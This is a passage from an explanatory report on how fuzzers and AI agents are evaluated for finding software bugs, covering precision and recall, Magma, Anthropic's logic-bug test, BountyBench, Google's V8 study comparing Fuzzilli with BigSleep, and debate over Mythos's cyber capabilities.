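| Planted bugs found | 40 | 60 |
| Recall | 40% | 60% |
| Precision | 80% | 3% |

Agent B scores higher if we count only the bugs found. But if each report takes half an hour to check, a developer spends 25 hours on A's reports and 1,000 hours on B's, which is under 40 minutes per real bug for A and almost 17 hours for B. An agent that reported every function in the program as faulty would be useless, even though its recall would be close to 100%.

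Developers of agents know about this problem. When Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for unknown vulnerabilities, its researchers validated each bug before reporting it, because a model can report bugs that don't exist. They concentrated on memory errors, which are easier to confirm than logic errors. Park and Yun's agent, AFuzz, writes and runs a test for each suspected bug, and a separate stage of the system validates the results.

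Such checks reduce the number of false reports that reach developers, but outsiders can judge an agent's precision only if its makers also publish how many reports failed them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised Anthropic for giving no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing automated tools when it announced the security abilities of a model it had not released to the public.

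A benchmark can avoid most manual checking by accepting only reports that include an input that triggers the bug. However, an agent then gets no credit for a bug that it describes correctly but cannot trigger, even though the description may be enough for a developer to fix the bug.

### Bugs that don't crash

Magma's bug AAH003 (CVE-2015-8472), the colour-table inconsistency in libpng, shows what can go wrong when a benchmark scores triggering alone. All seven fuzzers in the original experiments triggered it, but none would have detected it without the canary.

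An agent reading libpng might see that two ways of looking up the table's size can give different results and explain why. Unless it also supplied a triggering input, it would get no credit for AAH003, while every fuzzer got full credit. The agent would score lower on this bug even though its explanation would be more useful to a developer.

Magma's third measure, detection, doesn't solve this, because it relies on AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors. It can show that the fuzzers missed AAH003 but can't confirm that another tool found it. Recognising the fault automatically requires a description of the correct behaviour.

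Bugs that don't cause a crash can still be serious. Hazimeh and colleagues mention flaws that let users gain privileges they shouldn't have or run their own commands, and they warn that an evaluation without non-crashing bugs underestimates the number of real bugs. Some fuzzers look for symptoms other than crashes. SlowFuzz searches for inputs that make a program extremely slow, and NEZHA looks for differences between programs that should behave alike.

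Logic bugs are especially important in some heavily tested software. Park and Yun cite the developers of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, who found that most of its vulnerabilities are logic bugs that an attacker can turn into memory errors, and that few begin as memory errors. In CVE-2026-2649, which AFuzz found, V8's compiler stores a count in a field that is too small for it. Only the version that developers use for debugging checks for this, so whether a fuzzer detects the faulty count can depend on which version it runs.

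### Anthropic's test on 21 logic bugs

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* compared four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs. An oracle is a check that detects faulty behaviour, as a sanitizer does for memory errors. Logic bugs have no general-purpose oracle because each one breaks an invariant, a program-specific rule that the developers may never have written down.

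Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes the set-up. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs that had become public between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, three from the compression library zstd and one from another compression library, Brotli. For each bug, the test went like this:

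1. The model gets the source code from before the fix, but not the fix.
2. In a "blind" trial, it has to work out for itself which rule the code breaks. In an "informed" trial, the researchers tell it the rule.
3. The model submits up to 1,000 inputs.
4. After the run, a program feeds each input to the faulty version and the fixed version.
5. If any input makes the two versions return different results, the model has rediscovered the bug.

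The fixed version therefore serves as the missing description of correct behaviour, so the grader can detect a wrong result even if nothing crashes. The team ran each method three times per bug and counted the bug if any run succeeded. The table shows the results for Claude Mythos 5.

| Method | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
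| LLM-assisted fuzzing | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by the model | 0 | 2 |

In an informal proof, the model tries to argue that the program is correct, and each place where the argument fails may be a bug. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would lead to a particular result. In the informed trials of symbolic execution, the model identified 13 bugs while reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them, so a score based on the engine's output leaves out the other 11.

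The two reading methods clearly beat the other two, but the difference between code review and the proofs is much less certain. Even if code review found all eight bugs that the proofs found, plus three more, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

In the informed trials, when Mythos 5 was given the rule, code review found nine more bugs and missed only one. This suggests that producing a suitable input was much easier for the model than working out what the program was supposed to do. Someone looking for unknown bugs usually has no list of broken rules, so the blind scores are the better guide to that task.

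The fuzzer scored zero, but it may have triggered some of the bugs without detecting them, in Magma's terms. A fuzzer may run millions of inputs, while the model here could submit only 1,000 per run and had no crash to help it choose them. The fuzzer may well have executed inputs that would have given different results on the two versions. The test is still realistic in this respect, because a developer looking for an unknown bug has no fixed version to compare with. But the researchers chose only logic bugs, which fuzzers handle worst, so the result is weak evidence of how the four methods would compare on memory errors.

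The scoring is generous to the reading methods because it doesn't penalize failed inputs. A model could submit 999 useless inputs and one good one, three times over, and get the same credit as a model that was right at the first attempt. Anthropic's researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood the broken rule, but a lucky guess would also count, so the scores measure recall but not precision.

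Seventeen of the 21 bugs come from SQLite and image-png, so the result depends heavily on those two programs. Most or all of the bugs may also have been public before the models' training data ended. To test for contamination, the team asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code.

Anthropic also ran blind code review with nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 five, Mythos 5 eleven and Claude Mythos 5.2 fifteen. The four-bug gap between the last two could be chance, but the rise from one to fifteen is too large to be. Sonnet 4.5, the weakest of these four, is newer than any model in the published Magma comparisons, so those comparisons can't show how much current models would add, either as part of a fuzzer or as agents.

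### Real bugs outside the list

Hazimeh and colleagues don't count a fuzzer's crashes from unplanted bugs toward its Magma score, because automatic methods can't reliably determine how many different bugs caused those crashes.

This matters more for an agent, because a grader who has only the list of planted bugs could mistake a real discovery for a false alarm. In *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler*, Faisal (2026) reports that Anthropic's December experiments turned up 316 bugs besides the 21 in the benchmark. Of these, 189 were already fixed or known, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127 to developers.

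A grader with only the list of 21 would have counted all 316 as wrong. Even if the methods found every listed bug, only 21 of 337 different bugs, or 6%, would have counted as correct. Adding the 189 that were already fixed or known raises the figure to at least 62%. These percentages show how far a short list can distort measured precision, but they aren't the methods' actual precision because they leave out any false reports.

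Experts have to check the remaining reports. In a separate part of the study, the team looked for new bugs in the Rust compiler, macOS, the security chip project Caliptra and the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them. They found a Rust compiler bug, issue 160525, that lets supposedly safe code read memory after the program has released it. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, who is not a Rust expert, asked experienced Rust developers to verify the example before he filed it. He held back a batch of other candidates until someone could check them, to avoid flooding the project with poor reports.

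Researchers can also compare tools without a list of known bugs. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) did this by counting the vulnerabilities that an agent and a fuzzer reported in V8. This method can't show how many bugs both tools missed.

### Benchmarks made for agents

Several newer evaluations accept tools that read code, but their tasks differ, and a tool can do well on one without being good at another.

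The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, comes closest to Magma. Its organisers planted bugs in real open-source programs, and the competing teams built systems that had to find and repair them without human help. To get credit for finding a bug, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, and inaccurate submissions lowered a team's score. In the final, in August 2025, the systems together found 54 of the planted bugs and 18 that the organisers had not planted. Because the systems combined language models with conventional fuzzers, the result doesn't show how many of these bugs a model could have found just by reading the code. The final also predates the models in Anthropic's December study.

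CyberGym sets an easier search task. An agent gets a program with a known bug and a short description of the bug, and has to write an input that reproduces it. The input must crash the faulty version but not the fixed one, so an agent gets no credit for an unrelated crash. Since the agent knows that there is a bug and roughly what it is, the task is closer to SeedSmith's experiments than to a search for unknown bugs. An agent that raises hundreds of false alarms when it searches freely could still get a high score. Because CyberGym relies on crashes, it also excludes logic bugs such as AAH003.

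*BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, instead uses bugs for which organisations had paid outside researchers. The benchmark has 25 software systems and 40 such bugs, with rewards from $10 to $30,485. The bugs cover nine of the ten categories in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web security risks. One example is a missing permission check in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, that let one user delete another user's project. The server runs the code as written and doesn't crash, so a sanitizer would not detect the bug.

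BountyBench has three tasks:

- **Detect:** the agent gets the system without being told about a particular bug, and has to write an attack that works.
- **Exploit:** the agent also gets details of one bug and has to write an attack that uses it.
- **Patch:** the agent has to repair one bug without breaking the system.

For the second task, a checking program confirms that the attack works on the faulty version and fails on the repaired one. In the Lunary example, it checks whether the project has disappeared from the database. For the third task, the same attack must no longer work, and the system must still pass its ordinary tests.

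The first task is the hardest to judge, because the agent may find a bug that isn't on the list. An attack counts if it works on the current version but fails on at least one version with a listed bug repaired. It also counts if it makes one of the system's health checks fail, for instance because the server or database has stopped working properly. The agent can therefore get credit for some unlisted bugs, which is an improvement on Magma. But an unlisted permission error like the one in Lunary might not make any health check fail, so the agent would get no credit for it.

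In May 2025, Zhang, Ji and colleagues published results for five agents. OpenAI's Codex CLI repaired 90% of the bugs but exploited only 32.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Code repaired 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. The researchers' own three agents repaired between 45% and 60% and exploited between 40% and 67.5%. The models are now several generations old, so these scores are of historical interest only. Still, Codex CLI had the highest score for repairs and the lowest for exploits, which shows that ability on one task doesn't predict ability on another.

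BountyBench can also add up the rewards that organisations actually paid for the bugs an agent handled, whereas Magma counts an easy bug and a disastrous one equally. One large reward can outweigh dozens of small ones, so a single success or failure may change BountyBench's total a great deal.

Benchmarks like this take a lot of work to build. For each bug, the BountyBench team had to get the whole system running, reproduce the bug from a written report, turn it into an automated attack, confirm that a fix stopped the attack, and write tests for the rest of the system. Adding a bug to Magma takes fewer steps, partly because nobody has to first show that an input can trigger it.

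### Proving that there is nothing to find

When an agent reports no bugs, the program may have none, or the agent may have missed them all. Developers can't tell which is true of their own code from the agent's recall on planted bugs or the precision of its reports. They can find out, within limits, from a mathematical proof, and models can now write such proofs for real software.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem. Formal verification means stating a property of a program precisely and proving that it always holds, with a computer checking the proof. This used to take experts years. In the project, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs in the process that had gone unnoticed for years.

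The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, and the proofs cover the same entry points that fuzzers use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each proof concerns whether the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. It applies to every input smaller than 64 megabytes, and a fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of those even if it ran for centuries.

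The guarantee has the same limits as a harness. If a harness never calls a function, the proof doesn't cover that function, just as a fuzzer could never reach the header code in the earlier zlib example. A program can also exit normally after returning a wrong answer, so this kind of proof would not rule out a bug like AAH003. Proving that such a bug is absent would require specifying the right answer, which the models in the blind December trials also had to work out.

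The proofs also assume a model of the computer with a RISC-V processor and a simplified version of Linux, while most servers use x86-64 processors. A compiler produces different machine code for each type of processor, so a proof about one compiled version doesn't automatically carry over to another.

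## Do scores on planted bugs match what tools find in software in use?

A high score on planted bugs doesn't guarantee that a tool will find many bugs in software people use. Earlier testing has already removed many of the bugs that fuzzers find easily, and nobody knows what mix of bugs remains. Counting the bugs a tool finds is also difficult. When Google compared a fuzzer with an AI agent on the same program, the leader changed twice as the definition of a bug became stricter.

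### Six months on Chrome's JavaScript engine

Writing for Project Zero, Google's security research team, Groß compared two tools that Google regularly runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep is an agent that uses a language model.

Fuzzilli looks for bugs that ordinary fuzzers rarely trigger. A JavaScript engine begins by running a script slowly and recording what kinds of values each function receives. If a function runs often and has only added whole numbers, the engine compiles a fast version for whole numbers, with a check that switches back to the slow version if another kind of value arrives. Leaving out a necessary check can create a serious vulnerability. To trigger it, a script usually has to run the same code many times in the same way and then do something different. In *FUZZILLI*, Groß, Koch and colleagues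 describe how the fuzzer builds such scripts from scratch, using a simplified language of its own. Fuzzilli found 17 confirmed vulnerabilities in a six-month evaluation on the engines of Apple, Google and Mozilla.

Project Zero (2024) announced the BigSleep agent's first find in real software, a stack buffer underflow in SQLite, which is also one of Magma's programs. At the time, the BigSleep team thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective, according to a passage quoted in Hasnain's *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. Fuzzilli is such a fuzzer, so the V8 study shows how much the agent has improved in two years.

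Fuzzilli and BigSleep both look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually picks up a change within a few hours. BigSleep runs once a day, reviews the latest changes and writes a test case for each bug it finds. Both send their reports through ClusterFuzz, Google's system for sorting crashes, which files them in Chrome's bug tracker. Groß counted the reports from April 2026, when BigSleep's automatic runs began, to the end of September.

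| What counts as a bug | Fuzzilli | BigSleep |
|---|---|---|
| Any report | 316 | 441 |
| A report labelled as a vulnerability | 178 | 95 |
| A labelled vulnerability that developers acted on | 37 | 45 |

BigSleep leads in the first row partly because it reported many configuration problems, especially early on. In one case, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings didn't work properly yet. These problems were real but had little effect on users' security. Only 22% of BigSleep's reports had the vulnerability label, compared with 56% of Fuzzilli's.

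Fuzzilli looks almost twice as good in the second row, but that row includes duplicates and reports of behaviour the developers intended. On 11 May, for example, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it the same day, without any developer acting on it, because the test case no longer caused a crash. Groß thinks it was most likely a second report of a bug that somebody had just fixed. ClusterFuzz probably missed the match because the two crashes came from slightly different series of function calls, which is the weakness Klees and colleagues measured on cxxfilt.

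Groß therefore counted a report only if a fix referred to it and nobody had marked it as a duplicate or intended behaviour. That left 21% of Fuzzilli's labelled vulnerabilities and 47% of BigSleep's. This is the most useful of the three counts, though it can miss a real bug that disappears when developers rewrite the code for another reason.

Groß calls the final result, 45 against 37, roughly a tie. He gives no cost per bug. Google has made some effort to run ClusterFuzz efficiently but hasn't done the same for BigSleep, and it hasn't tuned either system to find the most bugs for the money.

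### How many of the bugs were the same?

Groß estimates from the bug tracker that 25% of the vulnerabilities overlapped. He warns that this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is the version divergence that Hazimeh and colleagues describe. If developers fix a bug soon after Fuzzilli reports it, BigSleep may never analyze the faulty code.

To get around this, Project Zero also ran experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 and estimated that the tools could in theory overlap by roughly 60%. Experiments on old bugs can err in the other direction, because of contamination or because developers improved the fuzzer after seeing what it had missed. The two estimates also cover different periods, so the true figure for April to September may not lie between them.

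Some rough arithmetic shows why the difference matters. Suppose the percentage means the share of all distinct vulnerabilities that both tools found.

| | 25% overlap | 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 16 | 31 |
| Found only by BigSleep | 29 | 14 |
| Found only by Fuzzilli | 21 | 6 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities | 66 | 51 |

If Google had switched Fuzzilli off, it would have missed 21 vulnerabilities in the first case and six in the second. Groß recommends running both kinds of tool. This seems right, since even six extra vulnerabilities in a browser are worth finding, though a company with a small budget might decide differently.

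The overlap also affects the estimate of how many vulnerabilities both tools missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. If BigSleep's 45 vulnerabilities are the first catch and 16 of them are among Fuzzilli's 37, the estimated total is 45 × 37 / 16, or about 104, and both tools missed about 38. If the tools shared 31 vulnerabilities instead of 16, the total would be about 54, and both would have missed only about three. The estimate is a poor substitute for a list of planted bugs because it depends so heavily on the overlap and assumes that the tools find bugs independently. That assumption is doubtful, since some bugs are probably easy for both tools.

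### What a planted-bug trial controls

Magma and the V8 study have almost opposite strengths.

| | Trial on Magma | V8 study |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs that count | A fixed list of old ones | New ones that developers acted on |
| Version of the program | The same for every tool | Changes from day to day |
| Computing budget | Can be equal | Not compared |
| Bugs that every tool missed | On the list, though some may be impossible to trigger | Unknown |
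| Programs | Nine in the current version | One |
| Repeats | Often five or ten trials | One six-month period |

Testing whether a new mutation method improves AFL++ requires the first design. The field study can't answer that question because Fuzzilli and BigSleep differ in nearly everything. Its advantages are that developers cared enough about the bugs to fix them and that the code is new, which greatly reduces the risk of contamination.

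Results on Magma and results on V8 can't substitute for each other. Magma has no JavaScript engine, so it can't be used to test Fuzzilli. BigSleep appears to have no published Magma score. Any such score would come from programs that parse images, documents and similar inputs, and Madadi and colleagues found that fuzzer rankings on one Magma harness barely predict rankings on another. V8 is no more representative than Magma's programs. Groß chose it partly because its bugs are complicated and its existing tests are good, and he leaves other programs, fuzzers and agents to later work.

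The kinds of bugs also differ. In a 2023 talk about Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith gave concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of simultaneous operations, as an example of bugs that are still hard to find by fuzzing. Magma's targets are all single-threaded, so being unusually good at finding these bugs would not raise a tool's score. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI is measurably changing which types of vulnerabilities people discover. Magma's ageing list of bugs may therefore become less representative of those people find today.

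Both designs do show that different tools often complement each other. In Magma's original trials, honggfuzz triggered six bugs that the top-scoring fuzzer missed. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a similar pattern in a controlled test of Jazzer, a fuzzer for Java, with and without language-model agents. The team, which won DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, had found that more computing power wasn't enough for Jazzer, because the hard bugs required structured inputs that random mutation couldn't produce.

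### The bugs that earlier fuzzing left behind

Most widely used software that people test with new AI tools has already been fuzzed for years. Because of this, a tool that does better than another on planted bugs can do worse on this software, even if neither tool changes.

Suppose a program starts with 100 bugs. A fuzzer can find 60 of them, while an agent can find 50, including 30 that the fuzzer can also find. The fuzzer finds more bugs in the original program. But if developers have already run the fuzzer and fixed the 60 bugs it found, the agent can still find 20 bugs and the fuzzer can find none.

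Magma puts fixed bugs back, so fuzzers can find the easy ones again. A field test on mature code mostly measures what a new tool finds that older tools missed. The program's maintainers want to know this, but it is weak evidence of how the tools would compare on a program that nobody has tested. The V8 study avoids much of this problem because both tools concentrate on new code, where earlier fuzzing has had little time to find bugs.

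A large number of AI finds in old code is therefore hard to interpret as evidence that AI is better than fuzzing. Groß writes that people have discovered hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of new bugs in well-fuzzed programs since powerful language models arrived. He links to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), in which the Chrome security team describes using its Gemini models to find, sort and repair vulnerabilities. These finds show that fuzzing had missed many bugs. Someone would have to run the AI on older versions of the programs to learn how many of the bugs removed through fuzzing it could also have found.

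Even heavy fuzzing can miss bugs that a fuzzer could find. Google (2024) already had a human-written harness that fuzzed a particular function in cJSON, a small text-parsing library, but an AI-written harness then exposed a new vulnerability in the same function. Google says such bugs survive partly because the same code can behave differently under different settings. A fuzzer can therefore stop reaching new code, as AFL++ did on cJSON in Yao's experiment, long before it has found all the bugs.

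### Three models with three different lists

Agents built on different models also seem to find different bugs. In November 2026, the security vendor Echo published a test of three models on three widely used open-source libraries, two for Java and one for JavaScript. The models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026). All three had the same code, instructions and tools.

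The three models reported 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, documented behaviour, faults that no input could reach and other false alarms, which left 121 potential issues. All three models found the same one of these issues, exactly two models found each of another 20, and only one model found each of the remaining 100.

This overlap is much lower than in the V8 study, but the figures aren't comparable. Groß counted vulnerabilities that developers had acted on, whereas Echo counted issues that had passed its own filter. False findings probably make the overlap look smaller, because two models are less likely to make the same mistake than to notice the same real bug. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, gives some idea of how many false findings were left. The models had rated 55 of the issues as high or critical, and Echo tried to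 exploit all of them:

- 31 were as serious as the models had claimed.
- 11 worked but did much less damage.
- 13 didn't work at all.

GLM-5.3 wrote the tests that Echo used to check every model's findings, including GLM-5.3's. A failed test could therefore mean that GLM-5.3 had written a poor test for a real bug.

Echo also ran each model only once per library, and two runs of Mythos 5.1 might have produced rather different lists too. To measure the effect of changing the model, Echo would have had to run each one several times and check whether lists from the same model overlapped more than lists from different models.

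Smith's account of one bug suggests that the models did search differently. Mythos 5.1 found the bug, which let a faulty 512-byte input crash any service that used a certain part of the JavaScript library. GLM-5.3 never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol looked at it but was searching for another kind of attack. Any of the three models could have had a different result on a second attempt.

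As in Magma, which model did best depended on the program. Mythos 5.1 had the most validated findings overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol led on one of the three libraries. The searches cost about $303 with Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. For the price of the Mythos search, Echo could have repeated the GLM search more than a dozen times. But repeating it would have produced more reports to check, and Mitchell notes that GLM-5.3 was the worst of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit.

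### Do benchmark scores predict field results?

A direct test would score a dozen or more tools on a benchmark, then give each the same budget to search current software. If the tools ranked similarly both times, the benchmark would be a useful guide. The evidence described so far mostly concerns one tool or one program at a time. For example, G2FUZZ's narrow lead on Magma gave little indication of its lead in current programs outside the benchmark, where it found twice as many bugs as its best rival.

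Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares both kinds of evidence for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026 and described as a leap in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. These are separate skills. Finding a bug means noticing, for example, that a program can write past the end of a buffer, while exploiting it means using that fault to take control of the program.

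Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploiting bugs, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The best competing model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, was about three months ahead of the trend.

In June, Epoch AI knew of no suitable public benchmark for bug finding that the best models hadn't already nearly solved. The closest was a private Anthropic test, built on OSS-Fuzz programs, in which a model has to find a vulnerability and then exploit it. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of attempts, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's December test on 21 logic bugs has since provided a harder measure of bug finding, but it covers few programs.

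Epoch AI therefore looked at software in use. Across 21 organisations, the number of high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so organisations searched much more code than before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same bugs. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting bugs, but that its practical advantage in finding them was uncertain.

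Mozilla made about 25 security fixes to Firefox a month in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. It made about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when it was using Claude Opus 4.6 with new software to direct the model's search, and 423 in April, after adding Mythos Preview. 80,000 Hours infers that both the software and the model made a large difference. The increases suggest this, but Mozilla's effort also grew over the same months, and the number of fixes depends on how many people are available to write them. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that more than 100 developers worked on the fixes.

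Two other projects had very different experiences with Anthropic's models, although other AI tools had already searched both. One was curl, a library for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked programs. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found bugs better than earlier tools.

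The other was radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. Its maintainer, who writes under the name pancake, had fuzzed it for years and fixed everything an OpenAI system found early in 2026. In the autumn, Anthropic's scanning service sent him 372 reports, each with a way to reproduce the fault. He found no false alarms among them, but some reports may share a cause, so there may be fewer than 372 distinct bugs.

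The difference may come from the code, since radare2 has more than a million lines and one main maintainer, who works on it as a hobby. But the scanning service also came out six months after Mythos Preview, and pancake gives much of the credit to the software that builds the program and checks each finding. A benchmark score for the model alone would not measure that software's contribution.
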